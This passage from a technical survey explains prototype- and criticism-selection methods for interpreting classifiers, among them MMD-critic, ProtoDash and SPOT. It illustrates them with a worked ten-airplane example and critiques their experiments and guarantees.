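Another reviewer doubted that a model could be both accurate and interpretable on complex problems, and pointed out that sparse linear models, which predict from a few features, already offer a compromise. Kim and colleagues answered that such models can't represent complex nonlinear patterns and that a short list of features is not always easy to understand. Their evidence was the recipe dataset, which was only moderate in size, so the reviewer's doubt about larger problems remains.

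Like k-medoids, BCM doesn't select criticisms or mark outliers such as the toy plane. When three programming teachers tried the interactive version on their students' code, even a single outlier in a cluster confused them. Kim and colleagues suggested presenting the tool as a way to explore the submissions rather than to organize them.

The most serious limit for the inspector is that BCM explains its own clusters and takes no account of how her classifier works. If she ran it on only the pictures that the classifier labels "airplane", the prototypes would summarize the right collection, but the subspaces would still list what the pictures have in common. BCM would mark the sky as important for the airliners in flight even if the classifier made no use of the background.

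### Bayesian Patchworks

A new case may resemble different past cases in different ways. A patient with a heart condition and a sports injury may share the heart condition with one earlier patient and the injury with another. BCM can take different features from different prototypes, but it has only a few prototypes, and each one's subspace is the same for every patient. Moghaddass and Rudin's Bayesian Patchworks removes both restrictions. For each new patient, it selects a set of past patients, called neighbors, and determines separately for each neighbor which features to compare.

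The copying rule changes accordingly. Each possible value of a feature gets the score

λ₀ + λ × (number of neighbors that are relevant for this feature and have this value).

Moghaddass and Rudin set λ₀ to 0.001 and λ to 2. If two relevant neighbors have high blood pressure and a third has normal blood pressure, the scores are about 4 and 2, so the expected probability of high blood pressure is about two thirds. The neighbors' diagnoses also count as votes on the new patient's diagnosis. In a second version of the model, neighbors that are relevant for more features have more weight in the vote.

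Moghaddass and Rudin tested the models on 274 patients with and without heart disease, 162 breast cancer patients, some of whom had a recurrence, and two sets of 500 diabetes patients. For the diabetes patients, the models predicted whether they would soon return to the hospital. The table shows the accuracy of the second version, BCM at its best setting, and a random forest of 100 decision trees.

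| Method | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Patchworks | 84% | 79% | 75.4% |
| BCM | 82% | 77% | 77.3% |
| Random forest | 83% | 78% | 83.1% |

The differences on the first two datasets are too small to mean much, since the accuracy of Bayesian Patchworks had a standard deviation of about seven points across the test sets. Moghaddass and Rudin say that all the methods performed comparably, and they want to choose between them by interpretability. But on the readmission data, the random forest was clearly more accurate than both case-based models. Bayesian Patchworks is also slightly slower than BCM and much slower than the other methods, so Moghaddass and Rudin recommend it for small datasets.

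Bayesian Patchworks can give examples much closer to the case at hand than BCM can. For one heart patient, the prototype from BCM matched 5 of the 13 features, while the top neighbor from Bayesian Patchworks matched all 13. But the explanation may be long, since a new patient has about 40 neighbors on average with 80 past patients to choose from and the setting Moghaddass and Rudin used. Moghaddass and Rudin show only the top four in their illustrations.

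The neighbors also change from patient to patient, so Bayesian Patchworks explains individual predictions but has no fixed set of prototypes to summarize a class. Moghaddass and Rudin warn that the method may be the wrong choice for policy decisions about subpopulations. The inspector faces a similar decision, because she has to approve or reject the classifier for all the aircraft it will classify.

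### Later methods that mark features

Several later methods also combine examples with selected features. *Natural Learning* (2024) searches for one prototype from each of two classes and the features on which to compare new cases with them. In one of its examples, a single feature of two training examples was enough to classify every case correctly. Unlike BCM, the method uses the labels, so it looks for features that separate the classes. Checking every pair of examples with every set of features quickly becomes impractical, because 20 features form more than a million sets.

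Other methods take the important features from the classifier they explain. *This part looks alike this* (2025) starts from scores for how much each feature contributed to the classifier's prediction, both for a new case and for its prototype, and highlights the features that are important in both. Karolczak and Stefanowski say a practical reason for showing only part of a prototype is that people have less to take in. They note that surprisingly few studies have examined how best to present prototypes of tabular data.

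For image classifiers, *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) measures how much each of the network's internal concepts contributed to its prediction for each training picture. It groups the pictures in a class by these contributions and finds a prototype for each group. If such a method marks the sky in a picture of an airliner, the inspector has some evidence that her classifier used the sky, provided the measured contributions are accurate. The same mark from BCM would show only that the pictures in the cluster have a sky background.

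## The view that typical examples need criticisms beside them: MMD-critic

If the inspector has seen an airliner in flight and a parked airliner, she may conclude that all the airplanes in the collection are airliners. A third picture of an airliner would only make her more confident. She needs to see something like the toy plane to find out that she is wrong.

Two years after the Bayesian Case Model, Kim argued against relying on prototypes alone in a paper with Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo. They agree that people reason from examples, but add that people tend to over-generalize from them. They think an algorithm can counteract this by showing minorities in the data as well as majorities. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses the prototypes first and then the criticisms.

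The argument depends on the data being uneven. If all ten airplanes were airliners in flight, one prototype would be enough without a criticism. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which examples people should label, also argues that real data are not clean enough for representative samples to describe them.

Giving the inspector more prototypes can show her an exception without identifying it as one. K-medoids with three medoids shows her the toy plane, but presents it as one of three typical airplanes. If she sees it under the heading "criticism", she knows it is an exception. There is a little evidence that criticisms help, since people in a very small pilot study classified pictures most accurately when they had both prototypes and criticisms.

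### The origin in model criticism

The idea of a criticism comes from statistics, where George Box used the term "model criticism" for checking a fitted model against the data. The usual way is to pick a statistic and compare its value in the data with the values the model would typically produce. For example, a statistician who has fitted a bell curve to some measurements might compare the largest measurement with the largest values in samples drawn from the curve. Choosing the statistic takes expertise, because each one reveals only the kind of problem it measures.

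In their 2015 paper *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani proposed a way to choose the statistic automatically. Their procedure draws artificial data from the fitted model and finds the *witness function*, the function whose average differs most between the real and the artificial data. Its highest and lowest points show where the model is most wrong.

The procedure detected a clear mismatch between a fitted bell curve and 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb had made to determine the speed of light. The witness function showed that the curve put too little probability in the center of the data and too much on either side.

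A test with handwritten digits came closer to what MMD-critic does. Lloyd and Ghahramani trained a neural network to generate digits, and a random sample of them looked convincing. They then displayed the digits closest to the peaks and troughs of the witness function. These showed that the network consistently made certain mistakes, such as producing a 0 when it should have produced a 7. A deeper network made almost no mistakes of this kind, but some of its digits looked "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out.

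Kim and colleagues applied the same reasoning to prototypes. They treated a set of prototypes as a simple model of the data and looked for the real examples where the prototypes and the data differ most.

### Squared MMD as three average similarities

MMD-critic measures how much two collections differ using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which was already a standard tool for testing whether two samples come from the same source. Gretton (2018) gives the example of testing whether digits made by a generative network differ significantly from real handwritten ones.

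For data x₁, …, xₙ and prototypes z₁, …, zₘ, the witness function at a point x is

w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ).

The witness function at x is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The prototypes under-represent the region around x when this value is positive and over-represent it when the value is negative.

MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over one collection and its average over the other, among all functions built from the kernel up to a size limit. The witness function, scaled to that limit, produces this difference.

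The squared MMD follows from averaging w over the data and subtracting its average over the prototypes. Over the data, the average of w is the similarity within the data minus the similarity between data and prototypes. Over the prototypes, it is the similarity between data and prototypes minus the similarity within the prototypes. Subtracting one from the other gives

MMD² = (average similarity within the data)
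− 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes)
+ (average similarity within the prototypes).

The averages within a collection include each example's similarity to itself. If the prototypes are the whole dataset, all three averages are equal and the squared MMD is 0.

In the ten-image example, 36 of the 100 ordered pairs consist of two airliners in flight, 9 of two parked airliners and 1 of the toy plane with itself. The average similarity within the data is therefore 0.46. If the only prototype is an airliner in flight, its average similarity to the data is 0.6 and its similarity to itself is 1, so the squared MMD is 0.46 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.26.

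Because the similarities in this example are all 1 or 0, a shortcut is to subtract each type's share of the prototypes from its share of the data, square the differences, and add the squares. For the same single prototype, this gives (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Here, MMD-critic therefore favors prototypes whose mix of types is close to that of the airplanes.

### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

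The average similarity within the data doesn't depend on the prototypes, so minimizing the squared MMD is the same as maximizing the rest of the formula with its sign reversed:

J(S) = 2 × (average similarity between data and S) − (average similarity within S),

where S is the set of prototypes. The first part measures relevance, because it is large when the prototypes resemble many examples. The second part measures redundancy, because it is large when the prototypes resemble one another.

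Checking every possible set would take too long, so Kim and colleagues use a greedy search. The user sets the number of prototypes, and the program repeatedly adds the example that gives the highest J. The table shows the squared MMD that would result from each possible pick in the ten-image example.

| Prototypes so far | Add an airliner in flight (A) | Add a parked airliner (B) | Add the toy plane (C) |
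|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| A | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| A, B | 0.016 | 0.216 | 0.127 |
| A, B, A | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.035 |

The program picks an airliner in flight, then a parked airliner, and then another airliner in flight. The squared MMD falls from 0.26 to 0.06 to 0.016. K-medoids picks the same first two but takes the toy plane third. MMD-critic picks a second airliner in flight because there are twice as many airliners in flight as parked ones, and its prototypes then match that ratio.

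An inspector with time for three pictures would then see two of airliners in flight. She can learn something about proportions from the repetition, but only if she knows that the method works this way. Otherwise, she might think one of the picks was wasted.

Adding any fourth prototype makes the match worse. Three airliners in flight would be too many out of four prototypes, and so would one toy plane. Squared MMD can rise as prototypes are added, unlike the total distance in k-medoids. The inspector could stop at three when it rises, but this rule wouldn't be reliable, because the squared MMD is only 0.003 with seven prototypes (four airliners in flight, two parked ones and the toy plane). Kim and colleagues let the user choose the number of prototypes and criticisms, and list rules for choosing these numbers as future work.

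The program also has to compare every example with every other one. The 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10 make about 12.5 million pairs, which a computer can handle easily. The billion images in Kim and colleagues' opening question would make about 500 million billion pairs. The researchers suggest that distributed algorithms could help with larger datasets.

### How MMD-critic chooses criticisms

When the prototypes are fixed, MMD-critic evaluates the witness function at each remaining example. It looks for the set of criticisms C that maximizes

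Σ |w(x)| + log det K,

where the sum runs over the examples in C, and K is the table of similarities between them.

The vertical bars mean that the sign of w doesn't matter, so an example can become a criticism whether the prototypes under-represent or over-represent its region. The next table shows the witness function for each type of picture in the ten-image example.

| Prototypes | Airliners in flight (A) | Parked airliners (B) | Toy plane (C) |
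|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| A, B, A | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.1 |

After the prototypes A and B, the largest magnitude is 0.2, so the first criticism is another parked airliner. Parked airliners make up 30% of the data but half of the prototypes. This discrepancy is real, but the inspector would see a picture much like one of her prototypes under a heading that suggests an exception. With only one prototype, the first criticism would be another airliner in flight. The toy plane ranks first only after the prototypes A, B and A, which bring the two kinds of airliner close to their correct proportions.

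It would help to show the inspector the sign of the witness function for each criticism. Lloyd and Ghahramani displayed peaks and troughs separately so that readers could see which digits the network produced too often and which too rarely. Kim and colleagues' slides describe criticisms as peaks of the witness function, which suggests under-represented examples, but their formula also selects over-represented ones.

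The second term, log det K, favors criticisms that differ from one another. It is the logarithm of the determinant of K, a single number computed from the table of similarities. For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If they are unrelated (s = 0), the determinant is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. The penalty is 0.29 at a similarity of 0.5, 1.66 at 0.9, and infinite for identical examples.

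In the ten-image example, the second term prevents MMD-critic from choosing two criticisms of the same type. If the inspector asks for two criticisms after the prototypes A and B, the program picks one parked airliner and then either the toy plane or an airliner in flight, which are tied at 0.1. Without the second term, it would pick two parked airliners.

### Why a lone outlier scores low

The toy plane's score of 0.1 is 1/n, where n is the number of examples. An isolated example is similar only to itself, so its average similarity is 1/n to all the examples and 0 to the prototypes. A score of 1/n can be enough to rank first among ten pictures, but it almost never is in a larger collection.

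Suppose there are 5,000 airplanes: 3,300 airliners in flight, 1,699 parked airliners and one toy. The prototypes are again two airliners in flight and one parked airliner. They match the data almost perfectly, since 66% of the airplanes and 67% of the prototypes are in flight. But even this small mismatch gives every airliner in flight a witness function score of about 0.007, while the toy scores 0.0002, the lowest of all 5,000 pictures.

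Lloyd and Ghahramani saw the same thing in the speed-of-light data. They fitted a second bell curve while ignoring two extreme measurements. The curve explained those two very poorly, but the test found no significant mismatch. They explain that MMD with this type of kernel detects "dense" discrepancies, in regions with many examples. They don't consider this a defect, because a test that looks for too many kinds of discrepancy becomes worse at detecting any of them.

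Kim and colleagues report that the criticisms chosen from their handwritten digits "clearly capture outliers". *SPOT* (2021) used a similar witness function with prototypes from a different method, and also describes the chosen digits as evident outliers. Both judgments come from looking at the selected pictures.

The diversity term may explain part of the difference. The formula adds it to the witness scores without any weight to balance the two. In a large dataset the witness scores may be a few thousandths, while two criticisms with a similarity of 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.29. After the first criticism, the program may therefore mostly choose pictures unlike the criticisms it already has, and an isolated picture is unlike all of them. In the collection of 5,000 airplanes, MMD-critic would pick an airliner in flight, then a parked airliner, and then, because of the diversity term, the toy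 plane, even though its witness score is the lowest of all. Running the method on the digits with and without the term would show whether the same thing happened there.

A conference reviewer raised a related objection to Kim and colleagues' paper, that the criticism step looked like outlier selection but the experiments compared MMD-critic only with methods for choosing prototypes. The reviewer called those methods possible "straw-men". The objection is fair, because many outlier detectors exist, and if one of them chose equally useful pictures, the inspector could combine it with k-medoids and would not need MMD. Kim and colleagues later listed a comparison with outlier methods, using human participants, as future work.

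The objection doesn't cover every kind of criticism, though. *MARGIN* (2017) describes criticisms as often being boundary cases, outliers or examples from under-sampled regions. It finds prototypes and criticisms together, instead of one after the other, by connecting similar examples in a network and looking for places where an MMD-based score changes sharply between neighbors. The kind of criticism matters to the inspector because a lone toy plane may be a labeling mistake that she can ignore, while the classifier will have to handle an under-represented group of parked airliners every day at an airport.

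### What the guarantee requires

A greedy search can go wrong because it never takes back an early pick. To show that MMD-critic's search is nevertheless close to the best possible, Kim and colleagues rely on a theorem from 1978 by George Nemhauser and colleagues. The theorem applies to any score F for sets of examples that has three properties:

- F is 0 for the empty set.
- Adding an example never lowers F. Such a score is called monotone.
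- An example adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. This is submodularity. In symbols, F(S ∪ {u}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {u}) − F(T) whenever S is part of T and u is not in T.

These conditions guarantee that, for facility location, a greedy search for m examples reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score. At any step, adding all m examples of the best set would close the whole gap to the best score. By submodularity, at least one of them must close at least 1/m of the gap by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After m picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original, which is never more than 1/e.

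J does not have all three properties in general, as the ten-image example shows. After one, two, three and four picks, J is 0.2, 0.4, 0.444 and 0.425, so the fourth pick lowers the score. Returns don't always diminish either. A parked airliner scores −0.4 as the only prototype, but it adds 0.2 when an airliner in flight is already a prototype.

Kim and colleagues give a condition that they present as sufficient for the guarantee. Each example has a similarity of 1 to itself, its similarities to all other examples add up to less than 1, and no two different examples have a similarity above

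1 / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

The limit is about 0.0008 for ten examples and about one in a billion for 1,000. To meet the second limit with a Gaussian kernel, any two examples would have to lie more than 6.4 bandwidths apart. A small enough bandwidth achieves this if no two examples are identical, but the kernel then gives two nearly identical photographs of the same airliner almost no similarity.

Under such a kernel, the choice of prototypes hardly affects J. For any four prototypes out of 1,000, the relevance part of J is about 0.002 and the redundancy part is about 0.25, so J is about −0.248. The best and worst sets of four differ in J by only a few billionths. The condition therefore holds only where any way of choosing prototypes, including a greedy search, would score very close to the best.

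The limit is this strict partly because it covers prototype sets of every size up to n. The formula behind Kim and colleagues' proof gives a looser limit for small sets, about 0.007 for four prototypes out of 1,000. That is still far below the similarity a useful kernel would assign to two airliners in flight.

The first pick is also a problem. The empty set scores 0, but under the strict condition any single prototype scores about −0.998, so adding it lowers J. The proof divides by a quantity that is 0 for the empty set, so it applies only to sets that already contain a prototype. Because Nemhauser's theorem starts from the empty set, the 63% guarantee does not follow even when the condition holds.

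The search for criticisms has a similar difficulty. Its score is submodular because it is the sum of the witness scores and log det K, which is submodular. But when every example has a similarity of 1 to itself, adding a criticism never raises log det K and often lowers it. The total can therefore fall as criticisms are added, so the theorem for monotone scores doesn't apply.

Greedy search may still work well in practice. In the ten-image example, it finds the best possible set of each size from one to four. Kim and colleagues list weaker conditions on the kernel as future work, but for now the evidence for the search has to come from experiments.

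### The test on handwritten digits

Kim and colleagues compared MMD-critic with k-medoids and Bien and Tibshirani's set-cover method on handwritten digits from US mail. Each method chose prototypes, and a nearest-prototype classifier then used them to label new digits. The similarity score was a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels.

They tested two versions of the kernel. The *global* kernel compares images without using their labels. The *local* kernel sets the similarity between two images to 0 if their true labels differ, so the program matches the prototypes to the data separately within each digit.

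One reviewer asked whether the local kernel needs the labels of the test images. It would need them to compare test images with prototypes, and this would make the test meaningless. A new 7 would have a similarity above 0 only to prototypes labeled 7, so its nearest prototype would always have the correct label. Kim and colleagues therefore used the local kernel only to choose prototypes, and the global kernel to compare test images with them.

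MMD-critic's error rates were similar to or lower than those of the other two methods. Its advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes, where the error fell quickly. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is useful for rapid summaries. But their graph runs to 4,000 prototypes, and one reviewer placed the advantage mainly below 1,000. Even 1,000 is far more than a person would look through.

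The global kernel did slightly better than the local one, which is a little surprising because its prototypes were chosen without using the labels. This is possibly because it compares images of different digits in the same way as the classifier does. The difference was too small to support a strong conclusion.

Kim and colleagues plotted error rates between roughly 4% and 18%. The reviewer who raised the point about outliers also thought that MMD-critic's prototype step did not differ much in kind from earlier distance-based methods, and the comparable error rates are consistent with that view.

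The experiment also doesn't test the criticisms, because the classifier used only the prototypes. A good criticism might make a poor prototype for classification. *MARGIN* relied on this expectation when it trained a classifier on the criticisms alone to see how badly they generalize.

### Dogs in costumes and planes on white

Kim and colleagues also ran MMD-critic on ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, using an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each picture. They judged the results by eye, and the prototypes looked reasonable. The criticisms for one breed included a black-and-white photograph and pictures of dogs in motion, while two of the criticisms for the other showed dogs in costumes.

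Kim and colleagues describe the pictures of dogs in costumes as unusual "but potentially frequent". If costumes are frequent, these pictures form a small cluster that the prototypes left out, rather than being lone outliers. This fits the witness function, which gives a cluster with 3% of the pictures and no prototype a score of about 0.03, however large the dataset is. The criticism would then be useful to an inspector, because a classifier that fails on dogs in costumes would fail regularly.

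Among the criticisms for the CIFAR airplanes, Bodria and colleagues found many planes on white backgrounds, which also suggests that such pictures form a group of some size. A single toy plane among 5,000 pictures would have had a much lower witness score. But the diversity term can also bring in isolated pictures, so the inspector should count the pictures similar to each criticism before deciding what it represents.

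Whether MMD-critic finds such a group also depends on the kernel's bandwidth, because a wide kernel can merge the group with a larger one. As the black-and-white photograph shows, "unusual" means unusual in the embedding, which may reflect a photograph's color as strongly as anything about the dog.

*TraNCE* (2025) breaks a network's internal responses to an image into concepts, such as an eye or a mouth, and uses MMD-critic's prototype step to choose training images that illustrate each one. An inspector could use such a summary to see what the network responds to in a wing or a tail, whereas MMD-critic on whole photographs would show her only complete airplanes.

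## The view that each example should carry a weight: ProtoDash and optimal transport

When MMD-critic chose three prototypes for the ten airplanes, two of them were airliners in flight. All its prototypes count equally, so it can represent one type as more common only by including more prototypes of that type. It would need all ten pictures to match the true mix of six, three and one exactly.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues proposed giving each prototype a weight for how much of the class it represents. An inspector with time for three pictures could then see an airliner in flight marked 0.6, a parked airliner marked 0.3 and the toy plane marked 0.1, and learn how common each type is. They don't allow negative weights, because they want people to be able to compare the weights naturally. A weight of −0.2 might improve the mathematical fit, but it would be hard to interpret as a share of a class.

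### How ProtoDash chooses

ProtoDash minimizes a weighted version of the squared MMD. For prototypes z₁, …, zₘ with weights w₁, …, wₘ, it is

MMD² = (average similarity within the data) − 2 Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0,

where μⱼ is the average similarity of zⱼ to the data. As with MMD-critic, the program can ignore the first term, so it maximizes the score

l(w) = Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

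It starts with no prototypes and repeats three steps:

1. For each remaining candidate, compute the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the candidate received a little weight.
2. Add the candidate with the largest gradient.
3. Refit the weights of all the prototypes together.

The program stops when it has as many prototypes as the user asked for, or when a new one would raise the score by less than a set amount.

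The gradient for a candidate is its average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the current prototypes. This is the witness function from the previous section, except that the prototypes are no longer weighted equally. ProtoDash therefore always picks the example that its current prototypes under-represent most, and MMD-critic might have shown that same example as a criticism.

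The table shows the gradients in the ten-image example.

| Prototypes and weights so far | Airliner in flight (A) | Parked airliner (B) | Toy plane (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A 0.6, B 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first pick, a second airliner in flight adds nothing, because the first one's weight of 0.6 already accounts for all six. The program picks B and then C, and the squared MMD falls from 0.10 to 0.01 to 0. MMD-critic's values after one, two and three picks were 0.26, 0.06 and 0.016.

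The weights equal the shares of the three types only because the similarities here are exactly 1 or 0. If the bandwidth were so narrow that each picture resembled only itself, every prototype would have a weight of 0.1. In general, the weights don't add up to 1. Gurumoorthy and colleagues mention a version with weights that add up to 1 as possible future work.

ProtoGreedy, a slower method from the same paper, tries every candidate, refits all the weights each time and keeps the candidate that raises the score most. It solves a small optimization problem for each candidate, whereas ProtoDash solves one per round. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that picking the candidate with the largest gradient, as ProtoDash does, maximizes a lower bound on the score that ProtoGreedy maximizes. In their experiments the two methods performed almost identically.

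### Weak submodularity and what the guarantee depends on

Unlike in MMD-critic, adding a prototype never lowers the score, because ProtoDash can always give it a weight of 0. Gurumoorthy and colleagues also allow any symmetric positive definite kernel, a broad family that includes the Gaussian kernel, so they don't need Kim and colleagues' strict limit on similarities. But the score is no longer submodular, so two prototypes may raise it more together than the sum of what each adds separately.

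Suppose half of a collection shows airliners in flight and the other half shows parked airliners, with a similarity of 1 within each half and 0 between them. The prototypes come from a separate archive that has pictures of both kinds and one of an airliner taking off, which has a similarity of 0.6 to both. The takeoff picture's average similarity to the collection is 0.6, against 0.5 for the others, so ProtoDash picks it first. Adding either an airliner in flight or a parked one would then raise the score by 0.015, but adding both would raise it by 0.070. If only one is added, the takeoff picture has to keep much of its weight to cover the other half, but it is no longer needed once both are added.

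The *submodularity ratio*, γ, compares the sum of the separate gains with the joint gain. In this case it is 0.031/0.070, or about 0.44. For a submodular score it is never below 1. A score is *weakly submodular* if the ratio can fall below 1 but always stays above some positive number. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that their score has this property. ProtoGreedy then reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score, where γ is the lowest ratio that can occur. For ProtoDash the guaranteed share is

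1 − e^(−3cγ/4C).

Here c and C describe how sharply the score can curve, and both depend on the table of similarities. If no example resembles any other, c, C and γ are all 1 and the guarantee is about 53%. But c can't be larger than 1 − s, where s is the highest similarity between any two examples. If one pair has a similarity of 0.9, the guarantee is at most about 7%, and if two examples are identical, it is 0. A large collection of photographs is likely to contain near-duplicates, so the guarantee gives little assurance about the summaries an inspector would use.

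Even so, ProtoDash can do much better than its guarantee. In the ten-image example, it finds the best set of each size even though many of the pictures are identical. In the takeoff example, its first two picks reach 78% of the best possible score for two. They fall short because the best pair is one airliner in flight and one parked airliner, and ProtoDash has already used one pick on the takeoff picture.

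### A low weight does not always mean an unusual example

Gurumoorthy and colleagues consider it an advantage that one method finds both prototypes and criticisms. They define criticisms as the examples that are farthest from the prototypes or have the least weight.

Both definitions give a sensible answer for the ten airplanes. With two prototypes, the toy plane is the only picture unlike either of them, and with three it has the smallest weight.

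But an example can also have a low weight because it is redundant. If ProtoDash makes a third pick in the takeoff example, the prototypes are the takeoff picture, an airliner in flight and a parked airliner, with refitted weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The least-weight rule then selects the takeoff picture as the criticism, although it resembles the collection more on average than the other two do. An inspector should therefore check whether a low-weight picture is far from the other prototypes before treating it as an exception.

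The distance rule avoids this problem. It would also find the single toy plane that MMD-critic's witness function ranked last among 5,000 pictures. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used the distance rule on handwritten digits and judged the results by eye. They thought their criticisms of the digit 0 looked much worse than MMD-critic's, which is an advantage if criticisms should look strange.

### Digits, shoppers and questionnaires

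Gurumoorthy and colleagues designed their digit experiment to test whether prototypes from one dataset can represent another. The candidates were 1,500 images with a normal mix of digits. The target sets had 5,420 images each, and the share of one chosen digit rose from about 10% to 100% across the sets. Each method chose 200 prototypes, because adding more improved the score only slightly. A nearest-prototype classifier then labeled the target images.

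When the target had an equal mix of digits, ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than k-medoids. As one digit became more common, ProtoDash became much more accurate, while the accuracy of k-medoids and MMD-critic hardly changed. When the target contained only one digit, almost all of ProtoDash's prototypes showed that digit.

This comparison favored ProtoDash, because k-medoids and MMD-critic chose their prototypes without using the target set. A target set of 3s is also easy to label correctly when nearly all the prototypes are 3s. In an appendix, Gurumoorthy and colleagues adapted MMD-critic to use the target set as well. This made it more accurate, but still less accurate than ProtoDash, which is better evidence that the weights help. The classifier used the weights only to decide which prototypes to keep. Choosing two or three times as many prototypes as needed and keeping those with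 the largest weights gave better results.

The second experiment used two years of data on about 80 million customers of a large retailer, of whom about 2 million belonged to its loyalty program. To predict how much customers spent, Gurumoorthy and colleagues trained a model on the loyalty customers plus about 1.5 million regular customers that ProtoDash had chosen to resemble them. They tested it on the 2015 spending of 9,878 people who joined the program a year later. The typical error was less than half what it was when they used the adapted MMD-critic's selection instead, and it was also lower than when they trained on all the customers. ProtoDash ran more than three times as fast as ProtoGreedy.

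This is a good result for choosing training data, but no one can study 1.5 million prototypes. The experiment's closest thing to a summary was a list of the 100 customers with the largest weights. The retailer's experts reported that 83 of these customers joined the loyalty program in 2017.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues call this reassuring, but they give no base rate for comparison. In 2016, 9,878 people joined, or about one in 8,000 regular customers if that count is complete, so 83 out of 100 is probably far better than chance. But the chosen customers' weighted averages were in the top 1% of regular customers for visits and the top 2% for spending, so a simple list of the most frequent visitors might have predicted new members just as well. Finding out what ProtoDash added would require comparing the two lists.

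The third experiment used 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For each one, ProtoDash chose ten prototypical respondents, and Gurumoorthy and colleagues measured how well those respondents represented the answers to each of the other questionnaires. They used the average ranks to decide which questionnaires were most important. ProtoDash's top ten overlapped more with a public health expert's list than the other methods' top tens did.

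Gurumoorthy and colleagues also found that the prototypes from the questionnaire on early childhood represented the one on income best. They take this to mean that early childhood "most affects" income, and cite a report on declining social mobility as support. The method cannot show such an effect. It measures whether two sets of answers are numerically similar, which can happen because of how the questions are coded or because a third factor influences both. The meaning of similarity is also unclear here, since ProtoDash assumes that both datasets have the same features, and these questionnaires cover different topics. One questionnaire can represent another better than the reverse, but this asymmetry does not show that one causes the other. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that such rankings could be a starting point for studying causes.

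### Weights from optimal transport

Gurumoorthy later worked with Pratik Jawanpuria and Bamdev Mishra on a method that replaces MMD with *optimal transport*, the problem of moving material from one arrangement to another so that the amount moved times the distance, summed over all moves, is as small as possible. In the ten-image example, each image starts with a tenth of the material, and the prototypes must hold all of it at the end.

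*SPOT* lets each prototype receive any amount, so the optimal plan sends each picture's share to its nearest prototype. A prototype's weight is then the fraction of the data closer to it than to any other prototype. These weights add up to 1 and are easy to explain to an inspector.

With the prototypes A, B and C, the weights are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two methods differ when there are only two prototypes. ProtoDash gives A and B weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and the missing 0.1 suggests that they don't represent everything. SPOT has to assign the toy plane to one of the airliners, so the weights are either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.4, and you can't tell from them that the toy plane fits poorly.

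When the prototypes come from the data they summarize, SPOT has the same objective as k-medoids, and counting the members of each k-medoids group gives the same weights. Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues later proved that SPOTgreedy, the main algorithm for this objective, makes the same choices as PAM's BUILD phase if BUILD can take its medoids from a separate collection.

*SPOT* makes two main arguments against MMD. The first is that MMD compares averages over whole collections, which discards information about individual examples, while a transport plan records which prototype represents which example. The second is that the transport score is submodular without any condition on the similarities, so the 63% guarantee for greedy search applies.

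SPOTgreedy was also faster, taking 55 seconds on average on ImageNet, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash. Adding ten prototypes at a time cut this to under six seconds, with only slightly worse results. SPOTgreedy was the most accurate of the three on digits and on ImageNet, both when the target classes were balanced and when one class made up half the examples.

A harder test used pictures of the same ten kinds of object from four sources, including Amazon product photos and webcam images. Prototypes chosen from one source had to represent another. The table shows the average accuracy over the twelve possible pairings.

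| Method | Prototypes as chosen | With a transport step added |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| ProtoDash | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| SPOTgreedy | — | 86.3% |

The transport step moves each prototype toward the target examples assigned to it, so an Amazon photo becomes more like a webcam image in the embedding space. SPOTgreedy includes this step, so the fairer comparison is with the right-hand column, where SPOTgreedy still leads by about nine points. But a prototype that has moved is no longer a real picture, so the 86.3% doesn't measure what a person would learn from looking at the originals. The table also gives no evidence that ProtoDash's weights help, since MMD-critic did slightly better with equal weights.

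Scientists have also used SPOTgreedy outside explainable AI. *Laue Indexing with Optimal Transport* (2024) applies it to diffraction measurements to select the crystal grains that best account for the spots on a detector. It sets the number of prototypes at the point after which another grain hardly reduces the transport cost, and someone inspecting a model could use the same rule.

### ProtoBandit

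SPOTgreedy compares every candidate with every example in the target set. ProtoBandit, by Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues, considers only a random subset of the candidates in each round and, like BanditPAM, estimates their value from random samples.

On digits with a balanced target, ProtoBandit needed as little as a hundredth of SPOTgreedy's comparisons, and its score was within 2% of SPOTgreedy's. The reduction in comparisons was about the same on CIFAR-10.

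The theoretical result is weaker than first published. In a corrected version of the paper, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k³, where k is the number of prototypes, rather than k. The change matters little for three prototypes but a great deal for 200. Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues also used an early-stopping shortcut in their experiments that the proof doesn't cover. ProtoBandit is mainly useful for collections much larger than the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10.

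### An argument for going back to equal weights

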